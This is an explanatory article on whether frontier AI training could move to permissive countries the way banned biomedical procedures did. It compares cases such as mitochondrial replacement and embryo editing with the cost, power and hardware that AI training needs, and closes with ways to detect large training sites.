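# Could frontier AI training move to permissive countries the way banned biomedicine did?

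## How did banned biomedical work move abroad, and what is the claim about AI training?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with weaker rules because the home country forbids or burdens it. Medicine and biology have a long record of this: patients, doctors and even a frozen embryo have travelled to countries that allow what their own do not. The claim about artificial intelligence (AI), modelled on that record, is that if strict countries restrict the training of the most advanced AI models, the most permissive country will host it instead, and the restriction will change little except the training's location.

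An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. A program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce its errors. A frontier training run takes months and produces one of the most capable models of its time. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Training and inference both require compute, which can mean either the computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), or the hardware that does it. That hardware is mainly AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Companies install thousands of them in data centers, buildings that provide power, cooling and network links. The host state is the country where a data center stands.

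The claim holds only if people want to leave when their government bans something and can take the banned work with them. The history of banned biomedical work supports the first condition reasonably well. The second depends on how much money, staff and equipment the work takes, how many patients it needs, who has to travel, and how outsiders find out about it.

### One embryo in a freezer

Mitochondria are the small bodies inside a cell that produce its energy. They have their own DNA, 37 genes that a child inherits only from the mother, and faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. Mitochondrial replacement is used to avoid passing on the faults. In the version relevant here, an embryologist removes the chromosomes from a donor's egg and replaces them with those from the mother's egg. Sperm then fertilises the rebuilt egg.

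Britain legalized the technique in 2015, under license. The United States has blocked it since December 2015 through a condition that Congress attaches to its annual spending laws. The condition forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorize trials of new drugs and biological products, from accepting any application for a trial involving embryos with heritable genetic changes, so no such trial can get permission.

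John Zhang, who heads the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) reports that his team rebuilt and fertilised five eggs. Four developed far enough to be transferred to the womb, but only one had the normal number of chromosomes. That embryo became a boy, born on 6 April 2016. Zhang told a journalist that he chose Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

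Zhang's team disclosed that it collected and rebuilt the eggs in New York, froze the embryo and shipped it to New Hope's branch in Guadalajara, which thawed it and transferred it to the patient. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022) reports that she then returned to New York to give birth. Early accounts had wrongly placed the whole procedure in Guadalajara, as Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in a correction in October 2017, after the team's disclosure. The clinic's ethics board in Mexico had approved the method, but no American board had approved the part done in the United States.

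Only one embryo, one patient and one short procedure moved, to a clinic that already existed. Gizmodo described the split as a legal workaround, since American rules were an obstacle to implanting such an embryo and Mexican rules were an obstacle to making one. It is doubtful that the workaround succeeded in either country. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argued that the team had broken Mexican federal regulations on fertility research, although at the time they still believed the egg work had happened in Guadalajara. The FDA sent a letter about the American half of the work.

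The public learned of the birth nearly six months later, on 27 September 2016, when *New Scientist* ran the story the team had given it. Other researchers could not check the claim at first because the team was holding back its data for a conference in October, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *"Three-parent baby" claim raises hopes — and ethical concerns* (2016) recorded. The scientific report, *Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer to prevent mitochondrial disease* (Zhang and colleagues, 2017), came out the next spring. It put the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the embryo at 5.7% and described the boy as healthy at seven months.

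### The FDA's letter, and what happened next

On 4 August 2017 the FDA wrote to Zhang, using his own article as its main evidence. The agency reasoned that rebuilding an egg is more than "minimal manipulation" of human cells, so the resulting embryo is legally a drug and a biological product. Using such a product on patients therefore requires an authorized trial, and Zhang had none. The agency also said that exporting it requires an exemption, which he lacked because he had not filed the certification or notification that the rules call for, and Mexico is not on the list of countries for which the law relaxes those rules.

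The agency also objected to the advertising. Zhang had promised in April 2016 not to use the technique again in the United States to support work abroad until he had an authorized trial. But his companies kept promoting it, both to families with mitochondrial disease and as a "solution to age-related infertility", a much bigger market.

The FDA could apply US law to Zhang, though he had done the decisive step in another country, because the laboratory work, the companies, the website and Zhang himself had stayed in the United States. Its letter asked for a written reply but imposed no penalty. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a study run and paid for by a Ukrainian company, Darwin Life-Nadiya, with a start date of October 2017, two months after the letter. Zhang is a main contact, at the same Columbus Circle address in New York where the FDA had sent its letter. The agency could stop the part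 of the procedure done in New York, but it could do much less about a version in which the clinic and the company running the trial were both in Ukraine.

The technique's falling price suggests how far it has spread since. Zhang told Gizmodo in 2017 that it could cost as much as $100,000, and *'Little Quality Evidence' for Marketing MRT as Fertility Treatment* (2017) gave a range of $80,000 to $120,000. In 2026 an investigation by *Nature* found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertising it for a little over £5,000 per embryo transfer, according to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*. Liu Xia (刘霞, 2026) reported in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that one Kyiv clinic's packages start at $7,400. That is a more than tenfold drop in nine years, though a starting price at one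 clinic and a full price at another are not strictly comparable. Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026), summarizing a separate investigation by the health news site STAT, writes that countries without regulation now routinely offer the procedure to visitors.

Most of these customers are women hoping to conceive with older eggs, not people with mitochondrial disease. Clinics began selling them the technique before it was clear whether it helps, and the evidence is still thin. Liu describes a 2023 study with 25 participants and six births, and a 2019 study with 30 participants and one birth, neither with a control group. The law professor Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, interprets the recent research more hopefully and argues that the American barriers harm patients.

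Nobody knows how many people travel for this. Doctors whom Liu cites worry that clinics have already produced many such children whom nobody is monitoring. Fertility travel in general is also poorly counted, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) calls a precise worldwide count "a goal rather than a reality". Travel abroad is not by itself evidence that a rule drove people out, because ASRM lists access, cost, and privacy or cultural comfort as reasons alongside regulation. For example, the number of Americans choosing European fertility clinics grew by more than 37% in a single year, according to a trade figure in KFF Health News' *High Fertility Costs Push Americans Abroad for IVF Treatment*, and the main reason is that treatment at home is expensive.

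### Stem-cell clinics and edited babies

Unapproved stem-cell clinics need even less staff and space. A typical one takes fat or bone marrow from the patient, spins it in a centrifuge and injects some of the result back, often on the same day. This requires only a doctor, a few assistants and ordinary outpatient rooms. Patients have flown to Mexico, the Caribbean and Asia for these treatments. Outsiders, like patients, find the clinics through their advertisements.

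Yet much of this business never moved abroad. In 2016 Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler searched the web for companies selling stem-cell treatments directly to Americans and found 351 businesses with 570 clinics, all in the United States. Sellers don't need to move abroad when a government seldom enforces its rules. Anyone predicting an exodus of AI training therefore has to assume that the restrictions will be enforced, and a government willing to enforce them at home may well also try to stop companies from moving their training abroad.

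The best-known case of forbidden biomedicine, the gene-edited babies of 2018, is often told as a story about lax jurisdictions, but it fits badly because He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in China with Chinese couples. He recruited eight couples, one of whom dropped out, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to make their embryos resistant to HIV. Three children were born. Most of the equipment was what a fertility clinic already owns. The Berkeley geneticist Fyodor Urnov, who strongly opposes the practice, explained on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the method is to make an embryo by standard IVF and then inject the editing tool into it. The news came out in November 2018, when a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public registry and He Jiankui then announced the birth of twins.

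He had not crossed a border, and the supposedly permissive country imprisoned him for practising medicine illegally. Johnson and Bowman treat this as the normal pattern, which they call "inherited regulation": a country with no law on a new technique usually has older laws on drugs, clinics or medical practice that officials can stretch to cover it. They find examples in the United States, Greece, Ukraine, China and Russia. A country that looks permissive may not have faced a case yet. A host state can become stricter after the equipment arrives, but the claim about AI training treats permissiveness as a fixed feature of a place.

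### A start-up looks at the Gulf

The most recent case links embryo editing to a region that is also seeking AI data centers. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* article *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that a San Francisco company called Preventive was working toward a child from an edited embryo and had been looking for places that allow the experiments. Its backers include Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Long told KQED that one possibility was the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. The reporters could not establish how the arrangement would work, with research in one country and clients in another.

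Preventive had raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025), and had incorporated in a shared office in downtown San Francisco. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, had written that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. He denied a report that the company had already identified a couple, and said it would not bring a baby to term until research showed the method was safe.

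The company considered the Emirates, but that is weak evidence that it would move there. A company only has to look abroad when it reaches a step that the law at home forbids, so early research can stay at home. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a start-up in New York that was testing its own technology for repairing defective genes on cells there in September 2026.

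The Emirates are meanwhile building related skills openly. In June 2026 Abu Dhabi's health department signed a five-year agreement under which Children's Hospital of Philadelphia will train Emirati scientists in gene therapy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CHOP will help build Abu Dhabi's gene-editing expertise in new partnership* (2026). This therapy treats living patients and does not involve editing embryos, but the agreement suggests that even a rich and willing host state has to import expertise, and that doing so takes years.

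### What made the work easy to move

Five features recur in these cases. They are the relocation conditions, and an activity that has all of them should be easy to move.

1. Low set-up cost. Zhang used a branch clinic he already had. A stem-cell clinic needs a few rooms and a centrifuge. Even Preventive's $30 million is small next to the cost of a frontier training run.
2. Inputs anyone can buy. Donor eggs, freezers, microscopes and editing tools are ordinary purchases, and no government or company controls the supply. Skilled embryologists are scarcer, but one or two can travel.
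3. Low visibility. Nobody outside can see an embryo transfer. The world learned of the 2016 birth from the team that achieved it, and of the 2018 births from a registry entry and an announcement.
4. Customers who can reach it. A patient can fly in, stay a short while and fly home with what she paid for.
5. Home law that stops at the border. The FDA could act against the laboratory work, the export and the advertising in New York, and had little hold on a clinic in Kyiv.

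The conditions are matters of degree, and the medical cases do not meet them perfectly. A clinic can go unnoticed while it handles five eggs, but to attract enough customers for five hundred it has to advertise on a website, which makes it visible. Home law also still reaches whatever the owner leaves behind, which tends to include the things owners value most, such as their companies and their freedom to live in New York.

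The list may also be unreliable because it was drawn from activities that moved. Those activities will share some features whether or not the features helped cause the move. The list needs testing on industries that were not used to make it.

### Coins and factories

An initial coin offering raises money for a project by selling newly created digital tokens over the internet. It should be one of the easiest activities to move abroad, because it needs no plant or scarce inputs and its buyers can be anywhere. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that the tokens sold by one such project, the DAO, were securities. This made many other offerings appear to fall under American securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines whether offerings then shifted to Europe, where several countries had friendlier or clearer rules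 and the European authorities had issued only warnings.

They counted offerings in eight world regions in each month from January 2014 to December 2021, which makes 768 region-months, and fitted this model:

*Y*<sub>rt</sub> = α<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + β(Europe<sub>r</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + ε<sub>rt</sub>

Here *Y* is the number of offerings in region *r* in month *t*, and "Post" means July 2017 or later. The α terms account for lasting differences between regions, the γ terms account for worldwide booms and slumps, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β is the extra change in Europe after the report, compared with the other regions in the same months. The estimate is 13.88 additional offerings a month, with a standard error of 6.63.

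Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Monthly offerings in Europe rose from 2.6 before the report to 18.7 after it, an increase of 16.1. The average for the other seven regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7, an increase of 2.2. The difference between the two increases is 13.9.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds. Europe was already far ahead before the report, and in a boom the leader gains most in absolute numbers. Europe's share of all offerings in the data rose from 43% to 50%. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the effect survives when they use logarithms, which measure proportional growth, and that Europe did not pull away from the other regions until the report came out. Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the idea that offerings left America. They reran the model with each other region in Europe's place, and North America's result was slightly positive, at about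 1.3. If American offerings had left, North America should have fallen behind. New projects may have chosen Europe while existing ones stayed put, or something else may have been happening in Europe at the time. Sharma and colleagues decline to claim that the report caused the shift.

To decide which projects were "in Europe", the researchers assigned each one to the country where its legal entity was registered, when they could find one. They acknowledge that this may reflect legal domicile more than where anyone worked. A founder could have moved an offering to Switzerland without leaving California. So the study is decent evidence that an activity meeting all five conditions tends to move toward friendlier rules, but much of that movement may have been only in legal registration.

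Factories are at the other end of the scale. Economists long expected strict pollution rules to drive dirty industries to poor countries with lax ones, but had trouble finding the effect in trade data. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier offered an explanation in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), a study of American manufacturing. For most industries, pollution control is too small a part of total cost to be worth moving for. The industries where it is a large part are among the least "footloose", the economists' word for able to relocate easily, because they have expensive plants, make products that are costly to ship, such as cement, or depend on being near related firms.

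That finding supports the relocation conditions, at least the one about set-up cost, and it suggests a serious alternative to the AI claim. A frontier developer under a strict rule would have strong reason to move, but whether it could depends on whether training is more like selling tokens or making cement. It seems to resemble both, because the finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to send anywhere, while producing it takes a very expensive industrial plant.

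### Hardware, company, or a connection

The coin offerings raise the question of what exactly would move, which people who make the AI claim usually don't address. "Training moved to the Gulf" could describe three quite different events.

A company can move the hardware by shipping AI chips to a host state and installing them in a data center there, which is the closest equivalent to opening a clinic abroad. The data center needs a building, a power supply and a government willing to host it.

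The company can move by registering in another country, or by transferring its headquarters, staff and ownership there, to escape the laws that bind it at home. Darwin Life-Nadiya, the Ukrainian company in Zhang's trial, was a modest example, and some of the coin offerings may have involved no more than that.

A developer can also use chips in another country over a network, through remote access, so that neither the developer nor the chips move. Medicine has no good equivalent, since somebody has to carry the embryo and the patient has to be in the room. An engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco can start a training run on chips in Malaysia that never enter the engineer's country.

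A rule that stops one of these can miss the others completely. A ban on shipping chips to a country does not by itself stop people there from renting chips elsewhere. If a government regulates what its own companies train anywhere in the world, those companies gain no advantage from using a foreign data center, though they may have a reason to become foreign companies. A developer that trains by remote access still depends on a host state that can see the building and cut off its power, and on a chip owner that can end the contract.

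## How much money, power and hardware does a frontier training run need?

Low set-up cost is the condition for relocation that frontier training meets least well, but how far it falls short depends on whether a company has to build its own data center. A single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which many large companies could afford. The data center costs tens of billions, takes about two years to build and uses as much electricity as a city.

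### How long a run takes

The largest training run with a documented estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the run used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Later runs are harder to estimate because the leading developers seldom publish the figure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2×10<sup>28</sup> for those of 2028. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports faster growth, with compute for frontier language models increasing fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading run would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 by December 2026. The Grok 4 figure is therefore low for today's frontier, but it is the best-supported number to use in calculations.

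The length of a run follows from a short formula:

days = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × 86,400)

Peak FLOP per second is a chip's maximum speed. Epoch AI uses 9.89×10<sup>14</sup>, the speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Nvidia rates the Blackwell chips in its newer GB200 systems at about 2.5×10<sup>15</sup> for the same kind of arithmetic. Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

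In one day, 35,000 Blackwell chips would then perform 35,000 × 2.5×10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.0×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 165 days.

| Days for a 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run at 40% utilization | 35,000 chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 418 | 49 |
| Blackwell | 165 | 19 |

At 30% utilization, every figure rises by a third. A developer with 35,000 Blackwell chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five and a half months, or a little over seven at 30% utilization. With the same number of H100s, it would need fourteen months. By then, frontier runs would use six times as much compute if they kept growing at their recent rate.

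Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same computing. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the 300,000-chip cluster in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 636 megawatts. In proportion, the 35,000-chip cluster would need about 73 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%. For comparison, Epoch's researchers estimate that just under 50 megawatts would power a small city like Albany, New York.

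### The price of a run and the price of a site

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by multiplying the chip-hours it takes by the hourly rent for one chip. At 40% utilization, a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 351 million H100-hours, which comes to about $700 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive run to date and also arrives at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

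The final training run accounts for only part of a developer's spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 money went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A law that forbids only very large runs would leave those experiments legal, so a developer could keep them at home and move only the final run abroad.

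The site itself costs far more. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has a capital cost of about $35 billion, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That works out to $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 35,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $4.4 billion and one of 300,000 about $38 billion.

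The closest medical comparison is the roughly $30 million raised by Preventive, the embryo-editing start-up. The Grok 4-sized run costs about 23 times that amount, the 35,000-chip cluster about 150 times, and New Carlisle nearly 1,200 times. The real gap is wider, because Preventive's money also has to pay for research, and a doctor who already has a branch clinic, like Zhang, needs far less.

### Who can pay

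Four American companies are paying for much of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The planned full-year total of $720–740 billion would pay for about twenty New Carlisles, though some of it goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Quartz (2026) put their 2025 total at $413 billion.

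Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that these four and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. SpaceX is trying to catch up and spent $7.72 billion on AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

A developer can rent all of this instead of owning it. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus put its compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending over the same six months was only $482 million. Anthropic rents its compute and, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, pays SpaceX alone $1.25 billion a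 month, which is more than the whole $700 million run would cost.

So a developer that wanted to train abroad would need a landlord there who had already spent the $35 billion, and landlords want long commitments. Tully totals Anthropic's infrastructure contracts at $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable. Other readings of the prospectus differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a higher one of roughly $800 billion. All of these totals are far larger than any lease an embryologist has signed.

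How many firms can afford frontier training depends on whether they want one run or a place at the frontier. Hundreds of companies could find $700 million. Far fewer could sustain the experiments, the staff and the next run, which will probably cost several times more. Epoch AI tracks five developers at the top, with these median estimates of the compute each was using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
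|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Amazon and Microsoft could clearly afford to join them, and a few Chinese companies and oil-rich governments probably could too. That makes about a dozen candidates, compared with the thousands of doctors who could open a fertility clinic. A government that wants to keep frontier training at home can therefore identify every candidate.

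Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, so a cluster of 300,000 H100s is about 1.5% of the total. The difficulty is getting that many chips into one place, or into a few places connected by very fast links.

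### What holds a run in place

Of these needs, electricity most strongly ties frontier training to a particular location. A site that needs hundreds of megawatts has to wait for the local grid to connect it, and sometimes for new lines and power stations. Developers can bring their own generators, but these can draw legal challenges. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in federal court, alleging that the company had installed 27 gas turbines for its Colossus data centers in the Memphis area without an air permit.

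Construction is slow even where power is available. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt sites take about two years to build, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. SpaceX reported that its two Colossus sites came online in 122 and 91 days, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), but a site can come online before it is finished. Epoch AI's records show that Colossus 2 had 280,000 H100-equivalents running in October 2025 and twice that the following April. A host state also needs a large number of electricians, pipefitters and cooling engineers, and a small country would have to bring many of them in.

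Lenders' requirements also make it harder to move training to a permissive country. Anyone financing a $35 billion building wants courts that enforce contracts and some assurance that the building will still be legal to use in ten years. A country that has not yet written rules offers little assurance of that. Security is another obstacle, because a thief could copy the finished model. A developer that trains in a foreign country has to trust that country's guards, technicians and intelligence services.

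Training doesn't have to happen near users, because no one is waiting for an answer while a model trains. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud industry between October 2023 and April 2024. The experts said developers could usually send training work to distant data centers without much loss of performance, whereas applications such as voice assistants perform worse when the server is far from the user. Engineers can also start and supervise a run remotely, as long as some technicians are on site to replace failed parts. The main exception the experts raised was data that cannot legally leave a region such as Europe.

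Developers can train models on distant machines over a network. This is usually given as a reason training could move anywhere, but so far it has helped the United States. Cloud companies put their most powerful chips near their first large group of customers, who were American. Developers elsewhere then had little reason to demand local capacity, since they could use the American machines remotely. One expert described the aim as "a few super units" that are not worth replicating everywhere. A permissive country would benefit in the same way only after somebody had built a super unit there.

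### Does sunk cost prevent relocation?

High plant costs helped keep the polluting industries in Ederington, Levinson and Minier's study from moving, and few plants cost as much as a $35 billion gigawatt data center. By this reasoning, the money companies have already spent on American sites will keep frontier training in the United States regardless of how the law changes.

The comparison with cement works is limited because AI capacity is growing so fast that today's sites will soon be a small part of the total, whereas a cement works can run for decades in a market that hardly grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, chips sold over the next year will make up about 60% of all the AI compute then in existence, and chips sold over the next two years about 84%. The record for computing capacity at a single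 site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, also according to Epoch AI. A company can therefore keep all its existing sites, build its next few abroad, and within a few years do most of its training there.

The investment companies have already made also loses value quickly. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises 49% a year, so the same money buys 2.2 times as much after two years, and the old chips are worth correspondingly less. Companies can also ship chips and other equipment elsewhere if export controls allow it, and Tully puts these at around 80% of a data center's cost. The land, shell and grid connection, which can't be moved, would account for roughly $7 billion of a $35 billion site.

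Companies chose their next sites some time ago, which limits the growth argument. Three of the four largest sites that Epoch AI expects to reach two million H100-equivalents or more by January 2028 are American: Google's Goodnight in Texas, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. A company that decided today to build its next gigawatt abroad would probably not switch it on until early 2029. Contracts slow a move further, though their terms vary. Most of Anthropic's commitments by value are binding, but either side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice.

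Sunk cost therefore keeps training in a strict country for only about two years. The fourth of those giant sites, Stargate UAE, shows how quickly the location of training could change. The Emirati company G42 is building it in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI's use, subject to American approval of the chips. If it reaches its planned two million H100-equivalents in January 2028, it will be larger than any site operating today.

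### Where the large clusters are

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first systematic map of AI compute in October 2023. They listed every region where six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered computing to the public, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could use in each. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions had AI-capable chips. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22. The American ones were much better equipped, and included eight of the nine regions with H100s. The ninth was in the Netherlands.

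The researchers sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North", which had chips suited to training, was the United States, China and 15 other countries, nearly all of them rich. The "Compute South" was 13 countries with older chips, good enough for inference. The rest of the world was a "Compute Desert" with no public-cloud AI chips. The census counted cloud regions but not the chips in each, and it left out private clusters and Google's own chips, so it is a rough guide to capacity.

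It is also three years old, and its groupings are out of date. In 2023 Malaysia and Indonesia were in the Compute South, and the Emirates and Portugal were in the Compute Desert. All four now appear in Epoch AI's records of large AI sites, which draw on satellite images and permits. The table compares some of these sites with the largest American ones and applies the formula above to each, assuming one developer uses the whole site for a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

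| Site | Country | H100-equivalents, 2026 | Days for the run | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 10 | |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 14 | |
| New Carlisle | United States | 818,000 | 18 | 1,700,000 (March 2028) |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 | 52 | 490,000 (October 2026) |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 | 113 | |
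| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | 174 | |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | 457 | 470,000 (September 2027) |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | none by mid-year | – | 250,000 (December 2026); 2,000,000 (January 2028) |

The Malaysian site already has enough hardware to repeat the Grok 4 run in under two months, or to complete a run of 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the LessWrong estimate for 2026, in about four and a half months. These are best-case times, because several customers may share the site and the links between its buildings may be too slow for them to work as one machine. So a site in a country that had only old inference chips in 2023 could now do a training run close to the current frontier.

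China is further behind than its number of cloud regions suggested. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own chips and has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That would make it slightly smaller than Alibaba's site at Zhangbei.

The United States has more of the 99 large sites that Epoch AI covers than any other country, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Together, the 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. But Epoch AI's records covered only about 26% of the world's compute in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Much of the rest must be in smaller clusters, and nobody has published a good count of where those are.

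### Opposition at home

Some data centers may leave the United States before any law restricts training, because local people don't want them or the grid can't supply enough power. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the highest concentration of data centers in the world. In March 2025 its board of supervisors ended automatic approval for new ones, and every application now needs public hearings. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

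Power shortages seem to matter more than protests. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported that the United States added less new data center capacity in late 2025, and the main obstacle was getting connected to the grid. Companies are also waiting for one another. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity it had expected to use.

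Some AI data center projects have gone abroad. The investment firm Brookfield has committed $10 billion to a 750-megawatt AI campus at Strängnäs in Sweden, and OpenAI and its partners have announced a 230-megawatt site in Norway. Both countries have plentiful renewable power. It is hard to say how much opposition to data centers in the United States contributed to these decisions, since cheap electricity and European customers would be reason enough to build there. A company that Loudoun County turns away can also try Texas, which is much easier than moving to Sweden.

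Singapore offers a better example of rules pushing data centers across a border. It restricted new data centers because it was short of land and power, and developers built in Johor instead, just across the strait in Malaysia. By mid-2025 Johor had about 5.8 gigawatts of capacity in operation, under construction or committed, roughly double the figure of a year earlier. High set-up costs therefore do not rule out regulatory arbitrage in heavy infrastructure. But the conditions were unusually good, because Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's own customers and Singapore had no objection to the computing itself.

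The places that take in this overflow are running into the same limits. Malaysia has since paused non-AI data centers, citing water and power. Quebec's public utility almost stopped supplying new large data centers in 2024, and later proposed charging them about twice what other big industrial customers pay. Ireland's regulator stopped new grid connections around Dublin in 2021. It lifted the ban in December 2025, but a new data center there must now have generators or batteries that can cover its entire demand.

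## Could a large training run be hidden?

Nobody outside a clinic can see an embryo transfer, which helped banned medical work to move. A data center large enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide, because it needs large cooling equipment, a heavy power supply and tens of thousands of chips, and because hundreds of people know about it. The computation itself is much easier to hide, since a site training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering users.

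### The traces a site leaves

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and on a large site the equipment that removes this heat usually has to stand outdoors. In satellite images, the equipment appears as rows of boxes or towers with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the nonprofit compiles its records of AI sites, also lists rows of backup diesel generators and a nearby electrical substation as features that help distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory.

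Satellite images are most useful to someone who already knows roughly where to look. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images are poorly suited to finding sites from scratch but much better for following construction once the location is known. In April 2025, for example, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and some of the foundation was still bare in August.

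Infrared cameras can also detect a data center's heat directly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night because its chips never stop. A steady temperature could reveal whether a finished building is in use, which ordinary images seldom do. The method is largely untried in public research, although a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution.

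Electricity companies can detect far smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities have found hidden loads of that size in British Columbia, where cannabis growers in the early 2010s were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with its customers' meter readings, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A frontier cluster uses thousands of times as much power as one of those sites, but the measurements belong to the utility, so a foreign government can use them only if the host state shares them.

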